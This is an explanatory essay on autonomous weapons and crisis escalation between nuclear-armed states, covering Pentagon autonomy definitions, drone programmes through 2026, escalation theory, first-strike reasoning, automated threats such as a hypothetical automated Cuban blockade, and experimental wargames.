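# Autonomous Weapons and Escalation in Crises Between Nuclear-Armed States

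## What autonomous weapons are and how crises escalate

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Simple devices that come close to this definition, such as naval mines, have existed for more than a century. Cheap drones and advances in artificial intelligence have since made such weapons more capable and more affordable. They matter most in a crisis between states with nuclear weapons, where one mistaken or misread attack could start a war that neither government wants. Much of the detailed research concerns a possible conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The same problem arises between India and Pakistan and between Russia and NATO, and it also arose in the crises of the Cold War.

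### Levels of autonomy

There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the US Congressional Research Service. Much English-language work borrows its terms from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that replaced a 2012 version. The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may still find and track them, determine when to fire and guide itself to them.

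The directive uses "specific group" narrowly, to mean a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, rather than all tanks of one model. An order to destroy the twelve tanks on a certain road therefore produces a semi-autonomous attack, while an order to destroy any tank of that model in the valley produces an autonomous one, even if the drone and software are the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original order still allows the drones to hunt the tanks one by one.

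Writers outside the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Defense Department, more often speak of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the weapon fires. Many loitering munitions work this way: these are drones that circle over an area with a warhead until they dive at a target. Operators of earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 flew it largely by hand and gave up control only in the final dive. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack alone while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on many warships is the familiar case. In automatic mode its radar finds an incoming missile and the gun opens fire within seconds unless a sailor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack. A naval mine lies in the water until a passing hull sets it off, and the crew that laid it may be hundreds of kilometres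 away. (The directive excludes mines from its scope, so the mine illustrates the idea without falling under the policy.)

A weapon's type does not fully determine whether it is autonomous. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, has been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with a human only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A change of setting or orders can therefore turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and an adversary would have trouble telling which it faces.

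American policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 directive, and it is also true of the current one. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons.

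### Why armed forces want autonomy

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a February 2025 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how drones in Ukraine became less effective from late summer 2024 as jamming and false GPS signals improved. Some Ukrainian units went back to steering drones by wire. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the target groups on their screens, but software meant the drones could keep flying and strike after losing the signal. The Belfer study concludes that fully autonomous weapons are necessary over the Taiwan Strait, where American planners expect to lose their links altogether.

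Speed is an older reason for autonomy. A fast missile leaves a ship's crew only seconds to react, which is why automatic guns have guarded warships for decades. The argument now extends beyond self-defence. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests that the pace of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

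The number of drones used in war is another reason for autonomy. *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, cites estimates that Ukraine has used as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. A force that wants to use thousands at once cannot give each its own pilot, so manufacturers promise teams of drones under one operator. The advocacy group Public Citizen warns that one person cannot meaningfully supervise a large swarm. That seems right, so an operator described as "on the loop" may have controls for the swarm without being able to prevent much of what it does.

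### What is in service at the end of 2026

Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences are common. Autonomous weapons for attack are rarer and much harder to confirm, because the proof is in software and orders. Ukrainian intelligence classed the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous; it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon of this kind. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, presumably not counting the older automatic guns. That month the White House also ordered a review and update of the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text.

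The Belfer study estimated that fully autonomous weapons fit to defend Taiwan were at least five years away, which means 2030 or later. The reasons it gave were limits on battery power and onboard computing, immature AI models, and a shortage of real data on how Chinese forces would fight a large war. Its main subject was Replicator, the Pentagon programme that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) reported the Pentagon's promise of "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers.

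According to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service report, hundreds of drones were in the field when the deadline passed in August 2025. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. Defense One (2026) attributed the shortfall to persistent technical faults and to drones that worked poorly with existing command systems. The aircraft the Pentagon confirmed buying included the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, which have normally operated with a human in the loop. Full delivery would therefore have produced a large drone force, but not necessarily a fully autonomous one.

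The Replicator name has since faded, but the funding sought for its work has grown. In late 2025 the Pentagon moved the portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group inside Special Operations Command, The Washington Times (2025) reported. For the 2027 fiscal year the White House requested $54.6 billion for the group, an increase of nearly 24,000 percent according to Defense One. Congress had not approved the money by mid-October 2026, when, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, officials were folding the group into another task force. Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, their insiders' history of the programme, argue that its core intent, approach and funding survive. They have an obvious stake in saying so, but the budget request supports their claim.

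On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the current timetable calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command "remains a concept", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

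Actual deliveries have been more modest and have gone elsewhere. During 2026 the Pentagon sent US forces in the Middle East more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. The Pacific and European commands are next to receive systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). Nothing in this public record contradicts the Belfer estimate. Of the obstacles the study listed, the limitations of AI models are the most likely to have eased since early 2025, but better models alone do not provide longer range, more battery power or data on a war that has not happened.

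### Crises and the ways they escalate

Political scientists usually define an interstate crisis as a situation in which leaders see a threat to something they value highly, believe they have limited time to respond, and think war has become more likely. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of the conflict. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder of 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Between groups of rungs he marked thresholds that both sides could recognise and might hesitate to cross. A worldwide blockade is rung 20, just below the threshold of nuclear use, and a limited nuclear attack meant as a demonstration is rung 21. Kahn offered the ladder as a metaphor. States can skip rungs or climb down, and two governments may disagree about which rung they are on.

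That last possibility causes much of the danger. In a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divides escalation into the usual three routes.

- **Deliberate escalation** is a step up that a government takes on purpose. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, India bombed a site at Balakot, inside Pakistan proper, where its aircraft had not struck since the war of 1971.
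- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from an intended act whose effect on the adversary the government did not foresee. In autumn 1950 American-led forces in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border. Washington ordered the advance and did not expect it to bring China into the war on the scale that followed.
- **Accidental escalation** follows from an act nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers that had lost their way dropped bombs on central London. Britain raided Berlin the next night, and two weeks later Germany began its sustained bombing of London.

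Autonomous weapons can play a part in all three kinds of escalation, and the last two are easy to confuse. If a commander releases a swarm against Chinese patrol boats and the software mistakes a civilian ferry for one of them and sinks it, any resulting escalation is accidental, because nobody intended to sink the ferry. If the swarm sinks the right boats, but Beijing regards an attack by unsupervised machines as a far graver step than Washington expected, the weapon has worked as intended and the escalation is inadvertent. Better engineering can help prevent the first error but not the second, which is Washington's misjudgement of how Beijing would see the attack.

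Nuclear forces make such misjudgements more dangerous. SIPRI gives the example of Russia's Iskander launcher, which can fire missiles with either conventional or nuclear warheads. An attacker who wants to disable only conventional missiles may accidentally hit part of the nuclear force. The danger is also greater between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, because short missile flight times leave leaders little time to check a warning.

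In a crisis, governments normally restrain their militaries through rules of engagement, the orders that specify when, where and against what they may use force. If the orders do not fit the situation, a commander can call headquarters. No one can send new orders to an autonomous weapon beyond radio contact, so its makers and users have to settle the relevant rules before launch. This is a form of predelegation, which means authorizing subordinates or machines in advance to use force under stated conditions.

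### Striking first

Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so. A small calculation shows what it depends on. Let *N* be the value to a government of avoiding war, *F* the value of a war in which it strikes first, and *S* the value of a war in which the enemy does. Let *p* be the probability, in its leaders' eyes, that the enemy is about to attack. If waiting leads either to an enemy attack or to peace, striking first looks better when

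*F* > *pS* + (1 − *p*)*N*, that is, when *p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*N* − *S*).

If leaders value peace at 0, war after striking first (*F*) at −60 and war after being struck (*S*) at −100, they would need to think an attack more than 60 percent likely before striking. If a new weapon makes a first strike more effective and raises *F* to −30, the threshold drops to 30 percent. If both sides could retaliate with devastating force after any attack, *F* falls close to *S*, and leaders would need to be nearly certain of an attack before striking. These numbers are invented and real leaders do not calculate this neatly, but the direction of the effect is general. Each side's fear of attack also gives the other a reason to fear one, a cycle that the economist Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

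Preemption is striking first in the belief that the other side is about to attack, which in the calculation means a high *p*. Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967 is the standard example, though historians still argue over how close Egypt was to attacking. A preventive strike is aimed at a more distant threat. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq might build a nuclear bomb years later. Warning time and reaction speed matter most in deciding whether to preempt. Leaders considering a preventive strike can take months to judge whether a war now would go better than a war later.

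### Three questions and the evidence for them

The most basic question about autonomous weapons in crises between nuclear-armed states is whether they make escalation more or less likely. Another is how far the law and the risk to civilians constrain strikes on inland targets (those on an adversary's land territory, such as air bases, missile units and command centres) compared with targets at sea. The law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would harm them excessively, and there are generally more civilians around an air base than around a warship. The last question is how leaders' views on striking first affect their willingness to authorise these weapons at all.

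No two nuclear powers have fought a war with fully autonomous weapons, so researchers cannot determine how these weapons affect escalation by counting cases. Theory can explain how a weapon might shorten or worsen a crisis, but not how often either happens. Wargames and surveys test the decisions of real people, but the participants know that no one will die, and simulations with language models have no human participants. Real incidents have real stakes, but most involve simpler machines or weaker opponents. Legal analysis establishes what a government is allowed to do, which is a poor guide to what it will do under threat. The record of leaders' past decisions comes from wars fought with other weapons.

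## Theory: why autonomous weapons might speed up or restrain escalation

Theorists have proposed six main ways autonomous weapons could affect a crisis, four of which lead towards escalation. Automated systems may react to each other too fast for people to intervene, governments may use force sooner when no crew is at risk, an adversary may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act, and autonomous sensors and weapons may threaten nuclear forces. The other two lead towards restraint. Governments may feel less need to avenge a machine than a crew, and a weapon programmed to fire when an adversary crosses a fixed line may make a threat so believable that nobody tests it.

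*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) concluded that it was unclear whether automation would help or harm nuclear stability overall. Theory still does not settle the question, partly because some of the mechanisms share a cause but have opposite effects.

### Machines that react to machines

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy, has warned of a "flash war". In such a war, two states might put sensors and weapons under automatic control because each fears being slower than the other. One state's drone passes close to the other's forces, whose software classifies it as a threat and responds in a fraction of a second. The first state's software classifies that response as an attack, and several more exchanges follow before an officer on either side understands what started them. Both programs may be working as designed. The escalation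 results from their interaction, which neither state can test beforehand because neither will show the other its code.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how automated retaliation systems could launch missiles in response to each other, in a loop similar to the one between trading programs in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent that day and recovered most of the loss within minutes. At the worst moment, high-speed trading programs passed more than 27,000 futures contracts among themselves in 14 seconds, with almost no net buying.

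Leys (2018) doubts that experience would teach states to predict how autonomous weapons will interact, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, a study built around five imagined crises. Armed forces keep replacing their software, so lessons from a clash between two old systems may not apply to their successors. A state also cannot make its weapons perfectly predictable, because an enemy with a more sophisticated weapon would exploit that.

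The market analogy has two weaknesses. A trading program can send thousands of orders at almost no cost, whereas drones and missiles have to fly to their targets and a patrol soon runs out of ammunition. Two patrols might destroy each other in seconds, but reinforcements would take minutes or hours to arrive, which would give officers time to intervene. A full-scale war at machine speed therefore seems unlikely outside cyberspace, where nothing has to travel. It is easier to imagine a very fast skirmish that destroys equipment on both sides and that neither government can explain. War also lacks the remedy used in the crash, when an exchange halted futures trading for five seconds and prices began to recover. No authority can pause two armed forces at once.

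Speed could also affect leaders directly. Horowitz and colleagues argue that, as conventional war gets faster, a government that fears an attack could destroy its nuclear forces before it can respond may put those forces on higher alert, delegate authority to field commanders or adopt a doctrine of preemption. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war quickly could also turn to nuclear weapons sooner. CNAS, a Washington think tank, also argued in 2021 that even secure and reliable AI could harm stability by speeding up war. But automation can also give leaders time, because software that sorts sensor data quickly may show them that no surprise attack is under way.

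### Force without crews

A government that sends soldiers to fight has to answer for their deaths. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that using machines reduces these deaths, which makes starting a war less politically damaging. They expect this to lead to more low-intensity conflicts between well-matched adversaries, and some of those conflicts could grow. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, calls this a moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when one doesn't bear the consequences.

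Nuclear weapons may strengthen the temptation. In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what is now called the stability–instability paradox: the more confident two states are that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, the freer they may feel to fight at lower levels. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson 2024) contrasts two readings of the paradox. On the "red-line" reading, fear of nuclear war limits small conflicts, so they are fairly safe. On the "brinkmanship" reading, every small conflict carries some risk that neither side controls, and states use that risk to extract concessions. Johnson prefers the brinkmanship reading. If he is right, a weapon that makes small clashes easier to undertake increases the nuclear danger even when every leader intends to stop well short of nuclear war.

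It is less clear that autonomy is to blame. Leys points out that stealth bombers and remotely piloted drones already let the United States strike with little risk to its own people. Autonomy would matter where it creates a new option. In one of his scenarios, a Middle Eastern dictatorship attacks protesters, and its air defences can shoot down crewed aircraft and slow drones but not stealthy autonomous ones. An American president who would otherwise have stayed out considers pledging air strikes.

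That dictatorship could do little to retaliate. The main danger in attacking China or Russia is retaliation, and sending a machine does not reduce it. The mechanism is therefore most plausible for patrols, harassment and shooting down drones, and much less plausible for a decision to bomb an air base.

### A malfunction or an order?

Suppose an autonomous weapon sinks a patrol boat because of a software fault. The owner says so, but the victim cannot check, because the evidence is either in code the owner controls or at the bottom of the sea. In a crisis, the victim may think it safer to assume the sinking was deliberate and retaliate. Leys describes a similar scenario in the South China Sea, in which an American combat drone classifies a Chinese air defence radar as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both systems and the logs that might have explained it.

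Automation may well reduce the number of fatal mistakes, since people make them too. The essay in The Forge argues that escalation depends on how many serious errors go unnoticed, not on the overall error rate, and that supervisors who spend their time watching a usually reliable machine are bad at spotting the rare failure. Researchers call the habit of trusting such a machine over one's own judgement automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that a third state could hack an autonomous weapon and turn it on its owner's rival, which would make a denial of responsibility more plausible and even harder to verify.

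The same doubt can help leaders back down. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence battery in Syria shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians. Russia suspects a malfunction in the automatic targeting system. Turkey, a NATO member, demands American military action. The United States wants to avoid war with Russia, so it treats a malfunction as plausible and asks for inspections and a withdrawal of the batteries. Leys argues that if no one is to blame, there is no one to retaliate against.

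Blaming a malfunction works only if the injured side wants to avoid escalation. Leys concedes that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway, to protect their credibility. A state that fired on purpose can also blame its software, and each use of the excuse makes the next one less believable. An ambiguous malfunction therefore seems likely to push leaders further in the direction they already favoured, which is dangerous when both governments expect war.

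### Threats to nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect it mainly by hiding weapons on mobile trucks and in submarines. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making such forces easier to find and destroy. Autonomous systems could make them more vulnerable still. Drones could watch roads for weeks, software could combine their images with satellite data, and conventional missiles could destroy whatever they found. A state that fears losing its deterrent this way might disperse its missiles, delegate launch authority or launch the missiles before they can be destroyed.

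Horowitz and colleagues doubt that a disarming attack would work. The attacker would have to find every launcher, send the locations to its strike forces and hit all the launchers before they moved, while the defender jammed the attacker's sensors and put out decoys. For example, if an attack on 50 launchers destroys each with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is about 8 percent (0.95 to the power of 50). At 99 percent per launcher, it is only about 60 percent.

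At those last odds, the 40 percent chance of nuclear retaliation ought to deter any sane government from attacking, but the defender may still put its missiles on alert because an attack would have a 60 percent chance of destroying its whole deterrent. Better tracking can therefore make a crisis more dangerous long before it makes a first strike attractive. The defender may also overestimate what its rival's software can do.

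*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) gives the most developed account of how such fears lead to unplanned escalation. Johnson adapts the work of Barry Posen, who identified three causes of inadvertent escalation during the Cold War.

- **The security dilemma.** Steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. A drone network built to find conventional missiles looks much like one built to find nuclear missiles, so the rival assumes the worst.
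- **The fog of war.** Leaders act on incomplete and misleading information. Faster operations leave them less time to correct it.
- **Offensive doctrine.** Armed forces plan to strike early. Forces that depend on digital networks have a further reason to do so, because each side can gain by blinding the other first.

Together these produce a spiral in which one state crosses a threshold it thinks harmless, the other regards the step as grave and responds, and the first sees the response as unprovoked aggression. Johnson describes AI as creating new rungs on the escalation ladder and shortcuts between existing ones.

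All three causes existed before AI, and Johnson accepts that a new technology affects escalation only by changing what leaders expect of their adversaries in battle. That makes his model hard to test, because leaders can believe almost anything about a rival's secret software. Johnson explains convincingly how a conventional war could lead to a nuclear crisis, but gives no indication of how often this would happen.

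### How much risky automation a state accepts

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear-armed states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are in their second strike. A confident state can wait when a warning arrives, because it could still retaliate if the warning proved true. A state that might lose its ability to retaliate in the first half hour has more to gain from acting quickly and will tolerate less reliable machines to do so. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to do this.

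According to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite, American officials worry mainly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more that their warning systems would miss a real attack. China has therefore invested in AI that could detect an attack sooner.

If one state's autonomous sensors make another fear for its nuclear forces, the second state may automate its warning systems and loosen its controls. Rapid reactions then become more likely, as does the chance that a malfunction will be misread. This could happen even if the first state never intended to attack those forces. A state could therefore reduce its own danger by not threatening its rival's deterrent.

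Few people expect leaders to hand over the launch decision itself to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives several reasons, including that no data exist for training a machine to fight a nuclear war and that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to share power. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is less sure that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, particularly a weaker state that was losing ground. A promise about the final decision also leaves a lot uncovered, because a person who has only five minutes to decide, based on an automated warning, is still formally in control.

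Horowitz also expects the danger to be greatest early on, when users are overconfident in the weapons. Users tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it falls short, and only later about the right amount. A crisis in the first years after two rivals field autonomous weapons could thus be more dangerous than the same crisis a decade later.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

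Governments may be more willing to use force when no crew is at risk, but the consequences may also be milder. In another scenario by Leys, an American fighter flies through airspace that China claims in the South China Sea, escorted by four autonomous aircraft. A Chinese drone comes dangerously close, and one of the escorts rams it. Both governments protest, but no one has died, so neither leader faces much pressure for revenge. Leys compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested the idea in wargames and found that players retaliated less severely for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

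Both sides know that shooting down a drone brings milder retaliation than shooting down a crewed aircraft. A commander who would never shoot down a crewed aircraft may therefore shoot down a drone, and a government may send drones where it would not have sent pilots. Leys concludes that crises over disputed territory could become more likely but less dangerous. The net effect depends on how much the drones reduce the danger of each clash and how many more clashes they cause. As an invented example, suppose two rivals have two clashes a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 5 percent chance of escalating. The yearly risk of escalation is just under 10 percent. If drones cut the chance to 1 percent per clash but raise the number of clashes to ten, the yearly risk is almost the same. With more than about ten clashes, it is higher than it was with crewed aircraft.

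Autonomous weapons can also weaken deterrence because people don't grieve for machines. American troops in South Korea reassure the country partly because a North Korean invasion would kill some of them, and no president could ignore that. Leys imagines Congress replacing them with robotic sentries. Even if the robots fought just as well, South Korea might doubt that the United States would go to war over their loss, and might build its own nuclear weapons.

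### Threats that carry themselves out

Leys also considers a remedy in which the United States would program the sentries to attack if a large North Korean force crossed the border, and to cut their own communications at that moment so that no president could call them off. The idea goes back to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Herman Kahn observed that a driver could win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, since only the other driver could then prevent a crash.

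Horowitz has applied this reasoning to the Cuban missile crisis. His approach, described in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, focuses on the greater speed of autonomous weapons and the reduced human control over them. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Horowitz asks what would have happened if the blockade had been enforced by automated ships programmed to fire on any vessel that crossed the line.

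The attraction is easy to show. Let *q* be the probability, in Soviet eyes, that the Americans will fire. Let *G* be what Moscow gains if its ship gets through and *L* what it loses if the Americans sink the ship. Sending the ship on looks worthwhile when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, that is, when *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, Moscow sends the ship on whenever it puts the chance that the Americans will fire below 20 percent. It might well send the ship on if it thinks Kennedy will lose his nerve. If it knows a machine will certainly fire, it turns the ship around, avoiding any deaths.

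But *q* is a belief, and the program changes it only if the Soviets know about the program and believe in it. Horowitz and colleagues stress how hard it would be to convince an adversary, because software is invisible and its owner could have left a way to override it. They compare the result to tearing out the steering wheel but being unable to throw it out of the window. If Moscow had put the chance that the machine would fire at 10 percent when it was really 100, the ship would have sailed on and been sunk.

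On 25 October 1962, Kennedy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* pass because it was unlikely to be carrying weapons. The next day American sailors boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, which let Washington enforce the blockade without humiliating Moscow. A program that fired on every ship at the blockade line would have attacked both. Programmers could have added an exception for tankers, but only if they had foreseen the need, and Moscow could have exploited any exception it discovered.

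The most dangerous moment at sea came on 27 October, when American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signals would be, but the crew apparently never received the message. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, had lost contact with Moscow and was stiflingly hot. According to later accounts by crew members, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped to calm him. The accounts disagree on details, including how close Savitsky came to firing. The incident fits a description in the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) of a crisis that came within one individual's judgement of going nuclear, beyond the control of any head of state.

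A machine instructed to fire if it came under attack and lost contact with headquarters would have registered both conditions as met. Restraint on B-59 depended on someone doubting the obvious interpretation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relays a similar concern about the crisis as a whole, that an AI built to assume rational adversaries might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. But B-59 is mixed evidence for human control, because an exhausted captain created much of the danger and better sensors might have told him that the charges were signals. It is stronger evidence against automated lines, because it shows that a warning can reach the adversary's capital without reaching the crew that has to obey it.

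Automation can also restrain the state that owns it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter, a system intended to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and, if the General Staff did not respond, to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. Moscow kept it secret, so it could not work as a threat. Former Soviet officers said it was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, since retaliation would follow even if the leaders waited and were killed.

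However, a credible automatic threat can also help an aggressor. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz imagined Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. An automated system might make that threat more credible and so protect the conquest. The threat would restrain whichever side has to move next, which may be the defender. Researchers have tested responses to automated nuclear threats in survey experiments.

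### Why the location of the target matters

A target's location would affect escalation even if there were no civilians nearby. A coastline is what Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke called a salient limit, a line that both sides recognise without negotiating it. In the Korean War, American aircraft bombed up to the Yalu River but mostly left the Chinese air bases beyond it alone, and China did not attack American bases in Japan. A warship on the high seas is outside anyone's territory, so a government can sink it and still present the fighting as local. A missile that lands in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, crosses a border that any Chinese leader would feel bound to defend. Loss of life does not follow the same pattern, since sinking an aircraft carrier could kill thousands of sailors, far more than most strikes on an air base.

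Inland strikes could also hit nuclear forces by mistake. China's DF-26 missile, like Russia's Iskander, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a single command centre or communications network may serve both kinds of forces. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon might attack part of a regional command system linked to the nuclear one. The defender could then mistake an attempt to stop its conventional missiles for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

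Autonomy makes it harder to avoid striking nuclear weapons by accident. An officer who selects each target can leave out the launchers that intelligence places in a nuclear unit. A drone sent to destroy any launcher of a certain model attacks whatever its sensors recognise, and they can't detect whether the warhead inside the missile is nuclear. If a nuclear unit moves into the area after launch, nobody can call off a drone that is out of radio contact. Commanders could bar the drones from certain areas, and a drone might stay out of them more reliably than a pilot in combat. But commanders would need to know where the nuclear units are, and the defender tries to hide them.

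At sea, the greatest nuclear danger is under water. Posen's Cold War work examined the risk that NATO, while hunting ordinary Soviet submarines in northern waters, would also sink the ones that carried nuclear missiles. Autonomous drones hunting submarines off China's coast could create the same problem. A commander might see the hunt as protecting shipping, while Beijing might see it as destroying part of its nuclear deterrent.

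Horowitz and colleagues give detailed reasons to think that drones will not make the oceans transparent. An attacker has to detect a submarine, identify it as one that carries nuclear missiles, follow it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Cheap drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and messages travel slowly and not very far under water. Only British and Chinese missile submarines have to pass through narrow waters to reach their main targets, and China's mobile land-based missiles can cover the same targets. The way sound and radio waves behave in the sea still limits drones, even though AI has improved greatly since 2019. A successful attack on a whole submarine fleet therefore still looks improbable. One missile submarine could much more easily be sunk by accident, and that could be enough to cause a nuclear crisis.

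Underwater weapons are also hard to call back. Leys ends his South China Sea scenario with autonomous American submersibles under orders to sink any Chinese warship. The two sides destroy each other's communications satellites, and two weeks later the UN arranges a ceasefire. One of the submersibles, which has not received news of the ceasefire, sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans have to admit that they cannot stop the others, and China breaks off the talks. Poseidon, Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo, would pose a similar problem. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at its reported top speed it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If Moscow could not recall it, negotiators would have to try to end the war while the torpedo was on its way.

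Attacks on surface ships appear less likely to cause nuclear escalation than attacks on the mainland, but a campaign against submarines does not appear less likely to do so.

### What would count as evidence

Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little experience with military AI to settle these arguments empirically. We can still state what each mechanism predicts and what would cast doubt on it.

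| Mechanism | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines react to machines | Logs of a clash in which each side's software set off the other's before any officer acted | Many close encounters between automated patrols that end without a chain of responses |
| Force without crews | Leaders approve missions for machines after refusing the same missions for crews | Leaders apply the same threshold to both |
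| Malfunction taken for an order | A government retaliates for what later proves to have been a fault | Governments accept credible reports of faults and limit their response |
| Threats to nuclear forces | A state disperses its missiles or delegates authority because a rival has fielded tracking drones | Nuclear postures stay the same as tracking improves |
| Less revenge for a machine | Milder retaliation after similar incidents, with no large rise in their number | Equal retaliation, or enough extra incidents to cancel the benefit |
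| Automated threats | An adversary stops at the line, and its records show that it believed in the program | An adversary learns of the program and crosses anyway |

Some of this evidence will be hard to obtain. When a threat works, nothing happens, and only the adversary's archives can show why. States also change their nuclear postures for many reasons at once. The lack of a crew should affect both how often governments use force and how strongly they retaliate, so a study that measures only one could reach the wrong conclusion about the overall risk.

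Experiments avoid some of these difficulties by varying one condition at a time. In early 2023 the think tank CSIS ran crisis games in which experienced players received different information about a rival's use of AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the differences had no observable effect on strategy. This result counts against explanations such as Johnson's, in which beliefs about a rival's technology drive escalation.

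## Wargames with human players

In a small number of experiments, including CSIS's games on AI and deterrence, people with government or military experience play out an imagined crisis while researchers record their decisions. The players sit around a table, take the roles of officials or officers, read a briefing on the latest events and agree on a response. Researchers have used these games to study how officials might react when an AI system kills people by mistake, and whether they would retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew.

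### How an experimental wargame works

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes games that train players from games that help analysts answer a question. Analysts may run a game once to explore an unfamiliar problem, or many times to compare what different players do.

An experimental wargame adds a controlled comparison. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, likens it to a drug trial with a placebo group. The organisers recruit players with similar backgrounds, divide them into teams at random and give every team the same scenario except for one feature. Half the teams might read that the enemy has shot down a drone, and the other half that it has shot down a crewed aircraft. If the teams that lost a drone only protest, while those that lost a crewed aircraft bomb the site that fired the missile, the presence of a crew is the likely reason,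 because chance decided which players read which version.

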